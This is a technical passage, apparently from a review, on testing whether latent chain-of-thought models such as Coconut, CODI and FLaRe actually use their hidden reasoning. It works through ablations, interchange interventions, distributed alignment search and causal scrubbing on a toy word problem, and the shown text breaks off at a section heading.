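Setting *α* to 0 removes the part of the thought that lies along these directions, and setting it above 1 amplifies that part. On arithmetic, removing it lowered every model's performance, while removing the same number of random directions (the random-subspace control) had no effect. So the damage came from losing those particular directions, not just from losing some dimensions.

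On the graph puzzles, removal left accuracy intact, but strong amplification changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the thoughts have some influence on these puzzles too. This evidence is weaker because *α* went as high as 100, and multiplying one part of a thought that heavily makes it very different from anything the model normally produces.

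### Removing one thought at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied which latent thoughts affect the final answer most. They set one of six thoughts to zero, let the model compute the later thoughts from the altered state, and recorded the flip rate, which is the share of problems whose final answer changed. They tested versions of Coconut and CODI built on each of three models: GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen.

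On GSM8K, several models reached flip rates of around 0.1 to 0.2 or higher. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rates mostly stayed below 0.1. Coconut generally changed its answer more often than CODI, and the stronger base models changed theirs less often. The most sensitive position varied, and in several settings it was a middle thought.

Zeroing a vector is an artificial change, so Li and colleagues compared it with five alternatives on CODI with Llama. These included replacing the vector with the average thought over all positions, replacing it with the average for the same position, and using several kinds of noise. The pattern across positions was similar, although the gentler changes flipped fewer answers. None of these six changes swapped in thoughts from another problem, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the model needs the content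 of a thought or just a typical vector in its place. The flips also include both right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right.

Li and colleagues also made the models stop early and answer after one thought, two thoughts and so on. On CommonsenseQA, the share of problems solved levelled off within the first few thoughts, while on GSM8K it often kept rising up to the sixth. This fits the removal results, but the measure counts a problem as solved from the first thought at which the model gives the right answer, even if it gives a wrong answer after a later thought. The share therefore can't fall as thoughts are added, and because CommonsenseQA has only five options per question, some of the rise there may come from lucky guesses.

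To trace how one thought affects another, they zeroed an earlier thought and measured how much the model's predictions for the correct answer changed at each later stopping point. In models that write out their reasoning, most of the influence ran from one step to the next. In the latent models, much more of it skipped intermediate thoughts, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last one. A decoder may therefore list three results in a sensible order even though the model didn't compute the third from the second.

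### Case studies of CODI

More detailed studies look at particular values in CODI. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, patched its third and fifth thoughts. *Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal et al., 2025) describes thoughts that store values alternating with thoughts that compute. This pattern fits Cywiński's choice of which thoughts to patch, but it also appears in readings of models that never had CODI's training, so the patching is more persuasive evidence that the stored values matter.

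Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task whose intermediate values are known exactly. Each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 3, 5 and 4, the intermediate value is 3 × 5 + 1 = 16. The next step gives 16 × 4 + 1 = 65, so the answer is 15.

The logit lens decoded the intermediate value from all six latent thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. A linear probe already decoded it at the marker that opens the latent phase, and did so from every thought with near certainty. A decoder would therefore report the same value for all six thoughts.

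Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input, which changes the intermediate value, and patched in clean activations. Patching the opening marker restored accuracy to 100%. Patching the first thought restored it to about 80%, and patching the second thought in the earlier layers restored it to about 70%. Patching the later thoughts didn't restore any accuracy. So the model had apparently worked out the value before its first latent thought, and patching some of the later copies had no effect even though they were perfectly readable.

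But another of Liang and Pan's experiments shows that some of those later copies are useful. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the opening marker, all six thoughts and the closing marker, accuracy fell to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing uniformly among 50 values. Restoring attention to any one of the first four thoughts alone recovered most of the accuracy, but restoring it to either marker alone did not.

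A patch at the third thought fails even though the model can answer by reading that thought alone. One explanation is that the patched run still contains corrupted copies of the value in the first two thoughts, and these outweigh the clean one. In the attention experiment, every copy is clean, and the model can answer from any of the first four. If this is right, zero recovery at a site shows only that correcting the copy there isn't enough while others remain wrong, and the model may still use that copy.

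When Liang and Pan corrupted the last input, patching the thoughts recovered no accuracy, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored it to 100%. The model seems to copy the last input directly to the answer position, rather than through the thoughts, and combine it there with the intermediate value from the thoughts. A decoder that reads the thoughts can therefore describe the first step faithfully but miss the second entirely.

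On tasks with four or more steps, the probes and the logit lens found only the last one or two intermediate values. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information the arithmetic discards. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only five different results, so most of the earlier information no longer affects the answer. If 50 is replaced with a prime number, multiplying by a nonzero number never merges two values. The model did much worse on this version, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable in its thoughts. The model is tiny and the task is artificial, but the result is a reason to expect that a latent reasoner won't always hold every step a person would write down.

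### Shortcuts, graded influence and early hubs

Researchers have drawn different general conclusions from such experiments. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders and that the model answers using shortcuts, or superficial regularities in the data. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and swapped thoughts between questions. Coconut's accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points, whereas swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy by between 19 and 50 points.

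This is good evidence that those models hardly needed their latent thoughts on those questions. But Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, so the models may never have learned to store anything useful about exam questions in their thoughts. The swaps also changed between 8% and 23% of Coconut's answers, which is more than one would expect if the thoughts were only placeholders. The result can't be generalized to arithmetic, where removing Coconut's thoughts does a lot of damage.

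Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, describing latent thoughts as faithful encodings of reasoning steps and the early ones as critical causal hubs. But in their own results, removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Keeping the first thought thus prevented only about a fifth of the changes, which is hard to reconcile with its being a hub.

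Small edits to an early thought had larger effects. Rotating it towards an answer changed 21.5% of outputs, and moving it along the gradient that favours the correct answer changed 24.1%. An early thought can therefore influence the model's output. But the experimenters chose the direction of each edit for its effect on the answer, so the results don't show what the unedited thought contributed.

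Chang and colleagues also transplanted whole sequences of thoughts between problems. This changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% when they transplanted written reasoning, though they take the result as evidence that a reasoning plan can transfer. As in RoT, using thoughts from another problem did less harm than removing the thoughts. This suggests that the model depends partly on having thoughts present and not very much on what they contain.

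Aswal and colleagues propose that latent thoughts influence a model to varying degrees, rather than being either used or bypassed. They also suggest that a model that still performs well without its thoughts may have switched to a route it would not otherwise have taken. This fits the arithmetic results well, since CODI loses much of its accuracy without its thoughts but keeps more than half. For Coconut on ProsQA, the shortcut reading still seems more accurate, because neither removing nor restoring the thoughts has any appreciable effect.

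The case for early hubs is harder to judge. Liang and Pan's patches worked best at the start of the latent phase, but Li and colleagues often found the greatest sensitivity in the middle, and Cywiński and colleagues found important values in the third and fifth thoughts. Early thoughts also have an advantage in these comparisons because the model computes later thoughts from them, so a change to the first can alter all six. A fair comparison would require changing the early thought while holding the later ones at their original values.

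## How does an interchange intervention test what a decoder says?

Restoring a clean thought can bring back Alice's 13 whether that thought holds the number of red balls she has left (5), the number she gives away (2), or the 13 itself. An interchange intervention can distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter writes down a hypothesis about how the model reaches its answer, predicts what a particular swap should do if the hypothesis is right, and then makes the swap in the network.

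### Writing the account as a causal model

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, express the account as a small causal model, also called the high-level model. It has input variables, and a rule that computes each of the other variables from earlier ones. Alice's problem has three inputs: *r*, the red balls she starts with (7), *g*, the red balls she gives away (2), and *b*, her blue balls (8). The account suggested by a decoded "5" adds one intermediate variable, *m*, for the red balls she has left:

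*m* = *r* − *g*, answer = *m* + *b*.

A rival account adds up all the balls first:

*t* = *r* + *b*, answer = *t* − *g*.

Both accounts give the right answer to every problem of this kind, so we can't tell from the model's ordinary answers which one it follows. The two accounts differ when we intervene on a variable, which means we set it to a value of our choosing, ignore its rule, and recompute everything that depends on it. Setting *m* to 11 in Alice's problem gives 11 + 8 = 19.

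In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a second input. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. To test this account, the experimenter runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), then copies the vector that supposedly holds the partial sum from the source run into the base run. If the account is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which differs from its ordinary answers for both the base (6) and the source (15).

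### Swapping in 11 red balls

For Alice's problem, the source could be a problem in which Ben starts with 14 red balls and 12 blue ones and gives away 3 red ones, leaving him with 11 red balls and 23 balls altogether. The experimenter runs the model on Ben's problem, saves the latent thought that should hold the 11, and puts it in the same position while the model works on Alice's problem. If that thought supplies the number of remaining red balls, the answer should change from 13 to 19, and a different result would suggest another explanation.

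| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 19 | The thought supplies Ben's 11 remaining red balls, and the model adds Alice's 8 blue ones |
| 13 | The model ignores the inserted thought, or relies on another copy of Alice's 5 |
| 23 | The model copies Ben's answer from the thought |
| 24 | The thought supplies Ben's total of 26, and the model subtracts Alice's 2 |
| 20 | The thought supplies Ben's starting 14, giving 14 − 2 + 8 |
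| 12 | The thought supplies the 3 that Ben gives away, giving 7 − 3 + 8 |
| Something else, such as 57 | The swap disrupted the model |

The source has to be chosen so that these answers differ. If Ben had 8 blue balls, his own answer would be 19, so copying it would give the same result as using the 11. If he had 7, his total would be 21, and the rival account would also predict 19.

A good check for disruption uses a source with the same remaining count as Alice's, such as a problem where someone starts with 9 red balls and gives away 4. If the thought supplies only that count, the answer should stay at 13. If the answer often changes to an unrelated number, the swap is causing damage that has nothing to do with the value.

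### Alignment maps, causal abstraction and IIA

The experimenter also has to specify which part of the network stands for *m*, using an alignment map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines this map as assigning each high-level variable a set of variables in the network and a function *τ* that translates their values into a value of the high-level variable. For inputs and outputs the map is obvious, since the output token "13" stands for the answer 13. For intermediate variables, experimenters have to propose a map and test it.

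The high-level model *H* is a causal abstraction of the network *N* if it doesn't matter whether we intervene before or after translating. For every input *x* and every intervention *I* on the network,

*τ*(*N* after *I*, run on *x*) = *H* after *τ*(*I*), run on *τ*(*x*).

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat a condition of this form as the fundamental rule of abstraction and derive several definitions from the literature as special cases. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on which definition suits which situation.

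Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds. Let *N*(*b*, *s*) be the network's answer to base *b* after it receives the chosen activation from source *s*, and let *H*(*b*, *s*) be the answer that the high-level model gives after the corresponding swap. Over *n* pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ [*N*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*)],

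where the bracket counts 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this score to quantify approximate abstraction.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an IIA of 1 for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. That conclusion requires testing every pair of base and source inputs. This is feasible for the network that adds three single digits, which has 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs. With word problems, researchers can test only a sample. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) therefore say that a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

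An intermediate IIA is harder to interpret, partly because a network can give the predicted answer even when the swap has no effect on it. If Ben also had 5 red balls left, the predicted answer would still be 13, and a model unaffected by his thought would pass. If a variable has only two values, the predicted answer may stay the same for about half of all random pairs. IIA is therefore most informative on pairs where the account predicts a changed answer.

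A middling score can also mean that the account is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 to judge statements of the form "(A and B) or C", where each part was true half the time. They tested whether an early site held the final truth value and got an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped inputs by whether swaps between them worked, the group that fitted the account consisted mostly of cases in which "A and B" was false. In those cases the final truth value is the same as C, so a site that held only C could give the same results as one that held the final truth value. Similarly, a thought that held only the starting number of red balls would pass our test on every pair in which both people give away the same number.

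Li, Tan and colleagues also use only inputs that the model gets right without intervention, so that they don't mistake the model's inability to do the task for a flaw in the account. They require each swap to work in both directions, so Ben's thought should change Alice's answer to 19, and Alice's thought should change Ben's to 5 + 12 = 17.

### Finding the directions to swap

Inserting Ben's whole thought also brings along everything else it contains. To swap only the remaining count, the experimenter needs to know which directions in the hidden state encode it. Suppose that the columns of a matrix *W* are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions. The swap is then

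*h*_new = *h*_base + *WW*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base).

It gives Alice's thought the values that Ben's has along those directions and leaves the rest of her thought alone.

Swapping individual neurons often fails because a network can spread one variable over several of them. Geiger and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a network that has two hidden neurons and outputs a positive number only if both of its inputs are 1. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so replacing the base's first input with the source's should make the output positive. But the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden neuron mixes both inputs. Copying the first neuron from the source gives an output of about −0.26. If we instead rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate from the source, and undo the rotation, the output is about 0.08, which is positive,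 as the account predicts.

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The experimenter picks a site and a number of directions, *k*, and starts with an arbitrary rotation. For each training pair, DAS rotates the base and source states, copies the first *k* coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The high-level model supplies the target answer, which is 19 for Alice and Ben. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the target more likely, without changing the network.

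*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which also learns *k* by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally, with an invertible function in place of the rotation, a subspace for each variable, and a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. If the function is flexible enough, it can make an account fit a network that doesn't work as the account claims.

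DAS can find structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). They tested whether the network first checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. However, both figures were measured on the examples used for the search, and the DAS figure is the best of three runs.

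DAS may also find directions that only look meaningful. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that did the task at chance. It couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it partly succeeded when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as a sign that DAS can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. But because DAS can raise the IIA of an untrained network when it has enough dimensions to search, researchers who apply it to latent thoughts should score the learned directions on new pairs and repeat the search on an untrained model.

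Researchers also have to choose where to search, and the search can take a lot of computation. Six latent thoughts in a 12-layer GPT-2 give 72 combinations of position and layer. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld narrow the list by measuring how a swap at each candidate site changes the output and matching those changes to the ones the high-level model predicts. Running DAS only at the promising sites was about as accurate as running it everywhere, and was about 3.6 times faster on binary addition and 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions. They use separate pairs to match the sites, choose the intervention and report its final score.

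### Stored result or stored ingredients?

Even an IIA of 1 does not show that the network has computed the value at the site. Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace and found a part that carried the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.97. The subspace therefore stored the words themselves rather than a judgement about them. When they tried to split the equality variable in the same way, the IIA stayed near chance, at about 0.51, so that network seemed to store the result of the comparison.

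The linear probe that does the subtraction itself has the same problem. Suppose again that a thought stores the starting number of red balls along *u* and the number given away along *v*, two perpendicular unit vectors, so that the probe *w* = *u* − *v* reads 5 for Alice and 11 for Ben. Replacing the value along *w* in Alice's thought with Ben's changes the stored numbers from 7 and 2 to 10 and −1. If a later layer subtracts the second from the first, it gets 11, and the model answers 19. The probe passes even though the original thought stored only the two numbers and not their difference.

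A swap along *u* alone would reveal this. It would combine Ben's 14 with Alice's 2, and the model would answer 14 − 2 + 8 = 20. If experimenters can find such a direction inside the subspace that appears to encode *m*, the thought contains the separate operands, and "11" isn't a faithful readout of it.

### Scoring the decoder

An interchange intervention doesn't need a decoder at all. The experimenter copies Ben's thought without translating it, and the 11 in the prediction comes from the high-level model. A site could therefore have a perfect IIA while a decoder misread it every time. To test the decoder, researchers have to run it on the same source thoughts and record three results:

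- how often it reads the source's value, here 11
- how often the patched answer follows that value, here by changing to 19
- how often both happen on the same pair

The third figure can't be calculated from the first two. If the decoder is right on 60% of pairs and the answer follows on 60%, both could happen on anywhere from 20% to 60% of pairs.

Pairs on which the decoder gets the value wrong are especially useful because they can help distinguish two explanations of its output. When the decoder outputs "11" and the model answers 19, the decoder may have read a value that the model was using, or it may have computed the correct value from traces of the question in the thought. These explanations predict the same answer as long as the model and the decoder are both right.

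Suppose instead that the decoder reads "10" from Ben's thought. If the patched model answers 18, the thought probably did supply a 10, so the model had made a mistake and the decoder read it correctly. If the model answers 19, the thought supplied the correct 11 and the decoder misread it. On such pairs, researchers should count how often the answer fits the decoder's reading and how often it fits the true value. Li, Tan and colleagues discard every problem that the model gets wrong. Some of these are worth keeping because they test the decoder better than correctly solved problems do, although correctly solved problems are better for finding the site.

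Swapping the whole thought also can't rule out that the decoder reads the 11 from one part of the thought while the model uses another. If the decoder is a linear probe, the experimenter can swap only the component along the probe's direction. The procedure also needs a positive control. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to make one by training a network so that its internal structure matches a chosen causal model. If an accurate decoder fails the test on such a network, the test is probably at fault.

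### The twin test

Ouali and colleagues came close to this design when they evaluated FLaRe. For each GSM8K test question, they made a twin that differs in one number. In one question, Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and the model has to work out how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the answer is 8 × 2 + 3 = 19. They ran the model on the twin, saved its entire latent thought, and inserted it while the model answered the original question. The model should answer 19 if it follows the inserted thought and 21 if it follows the original question.

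They changed only numbers that appear once in the question and enter a single step. Every result had to remain a whole number, and neither the new number nor the new answer could appear in the original solution. This left 824 pairs. They compared FLaRe with Coconut, CODI and PCCoT, which refines all of its latent thoughts together over several passes. All the models were fine-tuned from the same one-billion-parameter Llama. For a model that writes its reasoning, they inserted the twin's correct written steps. The table shows two versions of FLaRe because it has a second training stage, which trains it on its own thoughts that decode to a correct answer. The last column covers only the pairs on which a model answers both questions correctly without a swap. All figures are percentages.

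| Model | Keeps original answer | Follows the thought | Neither | Follows, when both solved beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.2 | 97.2 | 2.5 | 99.9 |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 91.4 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 47.7 | 76.1 |
| CODI | 19.8 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| PCCoT | 20.8 | 27.7 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| Coconut | 29.5 | 7.3 | 63.2 | 19.2 |

The 97.2% for written reasoning shows that the test can detect a model that relies on what it receives. Comparing this figure with those for latent models isn't quite fair, because the inserted written steps are always correct, whereas a latent model has to produce the twin's thought itself and may get it wrong. Such errors explain most of FLaRe's "neither" answers. On at least 96% of those pairs, FLaRe also gets the twin wrong when answering it normally.

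The last column removes much of this unfairness, although each model is scored on a different set of problems. Coconut still follows its thoughts on fewer than a fifth of the pairs. One likely reason is that this version of Coconut gains little from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, write out steps or use latent thoughts. On arithmetic, their Coconut-trained Llama scored only 0.9 points higher with latent thoughts than with immediate answers. That model was trained separately, so the match with the twin test is suggestive at best.

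FLaRe's second stage raises its accuracy on GSM8K from 55.3% to 59.1%, but the model then follows inserted thoughts less often and keeps its original answer more often. Ouali and colleagues also found that a thought from a different question does less damage after stage 2, when accuracy falls to 21.6%, than after stage 1, when it falls to 5.9%. Removing the thought does much less harm, leaving accuracy at 40.6% after stage 1 and 39.3% after stage 2. A wrong thought is therefore worse than none, which is good evidence that FLaRe uses the content of its thoughts. In contrast, Wei and colleagues found that RoT's accuracy hardly changed when it was given another problem's thoughts.

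But FLaRe doesn't often depend on that content. With the average thought, which carries no information about the particular question, it keeps at least four fifths of its accuracy, scoring 47.4% after stage 1 and 47.3% after stage 2. A FLaRe thought can override the question, but on most of the problems FLaRe solves, it could have got the answer from the question.

The twin test also doesn't show whether a model uses the intermediate value or copies the final answer. If Ann's age changes from 9 to 8, a model will answer 19 whether it takes the 16 from the thought and adds 3 or copies the 19 from the thought. Copying is possible for FLaRe, since its thoughts encode a whole chain of steps that ends with the answer, and equally possible for the model that writes its reasoning. Changing the 3 years to 6 in the source as well, so that its answer is 22, could distinguish the two cases. Swapping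 only the part of the thought that holds the 16 should then give 19 if the model uses that value and 22 if it copies the answer.

### Does the answer follow what the decoder reads?

Ouali and colleagues also scored decoders on the twin pairs whose edit changes an intermediate value. They read FLaRe's inserted thoughts with its own decoder and the other models' thoughts with the logit lens, keeping only the top token at each position. "Reads" means the decoder shows the twin's values. All figures are percentages of pairs.

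| Model | Follows | Reads | Reads and follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 44.1 | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 44.1 | 81.5 | 41.8 |
| CODI | 40.3 | 24.8 | 16.1 |
| PCCoT | 34.9 | 32.7 | 13.5 |
| Coconut | 8.9 | 44.7 | 6.4 |

Coconut clearly shows that a decoder can accurately read values the model doesn't use. The logit lens finds the twin's values in 45% of Coconut's thoughts, but the answer follows the twin on only 14% of those pairs. CODI's answer, by contrast, follows the twin more often than the logit lens finds the twin's values, so the decoder misses some of what CODI's thoughts contribute. A better decoder than reading the top token might find it.

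Ouali and colleagues emphasise that when FLaRe's answer follows the twin, the decoded thought shows the twin's values more than 90% of the time. But someone who relies on the decoder needs to know how often the answer follows the twin when the decoder shows the twin's values. The table implies about 50% for FLaRe after stage 1, 51% after stage 2 and 65% for CODI. FLaRe's decoder also shows the twin's values on over 70% of the pairs where the answer doesn't follow the twin, so its reading only modestly predicts whether the answer will.

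That may underrate the decoder. Ouali and colleagues explain that in most of these cases the twin's thought goes wrong after the value the decoder shows, and the model gives neither the original answer nor the twin's. If Ann's thought decodes to 8 × 2 = 16 followed by 16 + 3 = 18, and the patched model answers 18, the model has followed the decoded reasoning, including its mistake. The table would still count the pair as read but not followed. Comparing the patched answer with the final number in the decoded chain would show how many failures are of this kind.

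## How does causal scrubbing test a complete account of the reasoning?

An interchange intervention tests one claim at a time, such as whether a latent thought supplies the number of red balls Alice has left. A complete account of how the model reaches 13 also has to explain where the model uses the 8 blue balls, and it implies that anything it omits doesn't affect the answer. Causal scrubbing tests all these claims together by replacing activations throughout the model with activations from other inputs. It makes only replacements that shouldn't matter if the account is right, then measures how well the model still performs. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the method.

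### The network, the interpretation and the correspondence

In a computational graph, each node is a computation and each arrow runs from one computation to another that uses its result. A causal scrubbing hypothesis has three parts: a graph *G* of the network, a simpler graph *I*, called the interpretation, and a correspondence *c* that pairs each node of *I* with its own node in *G*. If an arrow joins two nodes in *I*, an arrow must also join their partners in *G*. Researchers can draw *G* in as much detail as they like, as long as its output matches the network's on every input in the dataset.

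Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and computes whether the first or the second is greater than 3. In the interpretation, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the two results. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so swapping A's activation between them should not hurt the network's performance. Swapping B's activation might, because the second number is above 3 only in the first input. Another node in the network, C, corresponds to nothing in the interpretation, so its activation can come from any input.

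The correspondence only pairs up nodes. Unlike an alignment map, it doesn't translate an activation into a value such as "5", so the test checks only whether paired nodes treat the same inputs as equivalent.

### Replacing activations from the output backwards

The experimenter draws a reference input from the dataset, which fixes the correct answer, and works backwards from the output node:

1. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a partner in *I*, draw a new input that gives the partner the same value as the reference input does.
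2. Treat that new input as the reference for the node, and repeat the procedure on the nodes that feed into it, until reaching the network's input.
3. For all the feeding nodes without a partner, draw one random input and take their activations from it.
4. Compute the current node from the activations collected.

Each branch draws its own inputs, so a single output can depend on many of them. One hypothesis that Redwood Research tested combined up to 51 inputs.

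Replacing an activation with one from a random input is called a resampling ablation. Redwood Research prefer it to inserting zeros or averages because a model may need a component's activations to look normal even if they carry no relevant information about the current input. RoT failed without latent thoughts but did almost as well with latent thoughts from another problem, so a resampling ablation would correctly show that their content hardly matters.

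### Recovered performance in two demonstrations

The score compares the average loss *L* of the scrubbed model with the loss of the ordinary model and of a baseline:

recovered performance = (*L*_baseline − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_baseline − *L*_model).

A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not hurt the model's average performance, and 0% means that the scrubbed model did no better than the baseline. Scores can fall outside this range.

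In the first demonstration, a small transformer classified strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers proposed that three attention heads, the units that move information between positions, pass the relevant results to the output. In this account, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The account recovered 88% of the performance when it also specified how the first two heads obtain their result, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified this for all three.

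These percentages look better than they should because the baseline is poor. The baseline shuffles the labels, which gives a loss of 4.30 because the model is then confidently wrong about many strings. The 72% account had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model classified 82% of the strings correctly, but always answering "unbalanced" would score 74%.

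The second demonstration shows why researchers should test the parts of an account together. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines how a two-layer model continues repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "Durs" and promotes the token that followed it. In the standard explanation, the head's queries (which determine what it looks for) and values come only from the token embeddings, while its keys come from an earlier head that attends to the previous token. When the researchers scrubbed everything else out of the values, the heads kept 90% of their contribution. They kept 79% when only the keys were scrubbed and 51% when only the queries were, but just 35% when all three were scrubbed at once. When the researchers also let the heads use nearby tokens and more of the first layer, the combined test recovered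 91%. A more specific version of that account recovered 86%.

Few researchers have taken up the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote that it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on many toy models, including some that do modular arithmetic.

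### A scrubbing test for Alice's problem

Neither demonstration involved latent reasoning, so the test described here is a proposed design, not a published experiment. Suppose a model produces six latent thoughts, and a decoder reads the number of remaining red balls from the third and finds nothing in the other five. This suggests an account in which the model, when it answers, gets the number of remaining red balls from the third thought and the number of blue balls from the question, and uses none of the other thoughts.

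The experimenter writes many problems from one template, so each number always appears at the same position. The model produces six thoughts for each problem, and the experimenter saves the keys and values for the question and the thoughts. To scrub Alice's run, the experimenter assembles a new cache from three source problems and has the model answer from it.

| Part of the cache | What must match Alice's problem | Example of a source | Source's own answer |
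|---|---|---|---|
| Third thought | Red balls left (5) | 9 red, gives away 4, 3 blue | 8 |
| Question | Blue balls (8) | 12 red, gives away 2, 8 blue | 18 |
| Other five thoughts | Nothing | Ben: 14 red, gives away 3, 12 blue | 23 |

The cache contains nothing from Alice's own run. If the account is right, the model should still answer 5 + 8 = 13, although none of the source problems has that answer.

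The experimenter repeats this for many reference problems, drawing new sources each time. The score can use accuracy instead of loss. If the model normally gets 90% right, gets 5% right when every source is random, and gets 56% right after scrubbing, the scrubbed model recovers (56 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 60% of its performance.

A large drop in accuracy counts against the account as a whole, and the wrong answers help locate the error. An answer of 8 suggests that the model copies a final answer stored in the third thought. An answer of 18 suggests that it works from the question and ignores the thoughts, while 19 suggests that it takes the number of remaining red balls (11) from one of Ben's thoughts. The experimenter can then loosen one restriction at a time. If accuracy returns when the other five thoughts also come from a problem with 5 red balls left, those thoughts probably hold copies of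 the red-ball count that the account left out. Liang and Pan's small CODI model would probably fail the original test because it can read its intermediate value from any of its first four thoughts.

So far the test doesn't cover how the model produces the third thought. A more detailed account might claim that the model computes it from the starting number and the number given away, without using the first two thoughts. The experimenter would then scrub the run that produces the third thought as well. For the first row of the table, the question in that run would need the same starting number, 9, and the same number given away, 4, but it could have any number of blue balls. The first two thoughts could come from any problem.

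### Testing what the decoder leaves out

A single swap can confirm the decoded "5" even when the account is incomplete. Suppose the model stores the number of blue balls in its fourth thought and reads it from there rather than from the question. When the experimenter inserts Ben's third thought into Alice's run, the fourth thought still holds Alice's 8, so the answer changes to 19, as the account predicts. In the scrubbed run, the fourth thought comes from Ben and holds 12, so the model answers 5 + 12 = 17. This answer shows that the decoder missed something the model uses.

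The experimenter can also test the decoder more directly by choosing sources according to its readings. The third thought could come from any problem where the decoder reads "5", even if the true number is different. If accuracy stays high, the reading captures most of the information the model uses from that thought. If accuracy falls but stays high when the experimenter matches the true number instead, the decoder is probably misreading some of the thoughts.

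### How wrong accounts can pass

A vague account can pass because it rules out very little. If the interpretation treats the whole model as a single node that outputs the correct answer, swaps are allowed only between problems with the same answer, so the account recovers all of the performance whatever happens inside the model. Extremely detailed decoder readings create a similar problem, because hardly any two thoughts have the same reading, which leaves almost nothing to swap. A score is therefore informative only alongside a description of how much the experimenter could replace under the account.

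Two different accounts can also be equivalent on a particular dataset. If everyone in the dataset gives away 2 red balls, scrubbing, like interchange interventions, can't distinguish the remaining count from the starting number. Close correlations cause a milder form of this problem. In the bracket demonstration, an early account omitted the check for an opening bracket at the start and still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but the missing check couldn't be identified from the first score.

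Scrubbing may remove errors that the model makes. Redwood Research describe models that use a rule of thumb and suppress it with other components when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, those components only do harm, so an account that ignores them can make the rule look more effective than it is. Something similar might happen with mixed-stage Coconut, which does better on arithmetic without its latent thoughts. An account that calls those thoughts irrelevant might recover more than 100% even though they strongly influence the answer.

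Drawing inputs independently can also reduce noise. If two components each add the same error, with a variance of 1, the total error has a variance of 4. If scrubbing computes the components on unrelated inputs, the variance is only 2, and the scrubbed model may perform better than it should. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis, to see whether any substantially changes the score. Here, the adversary could require both components to come from the same input.

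### Why a correct account might fail

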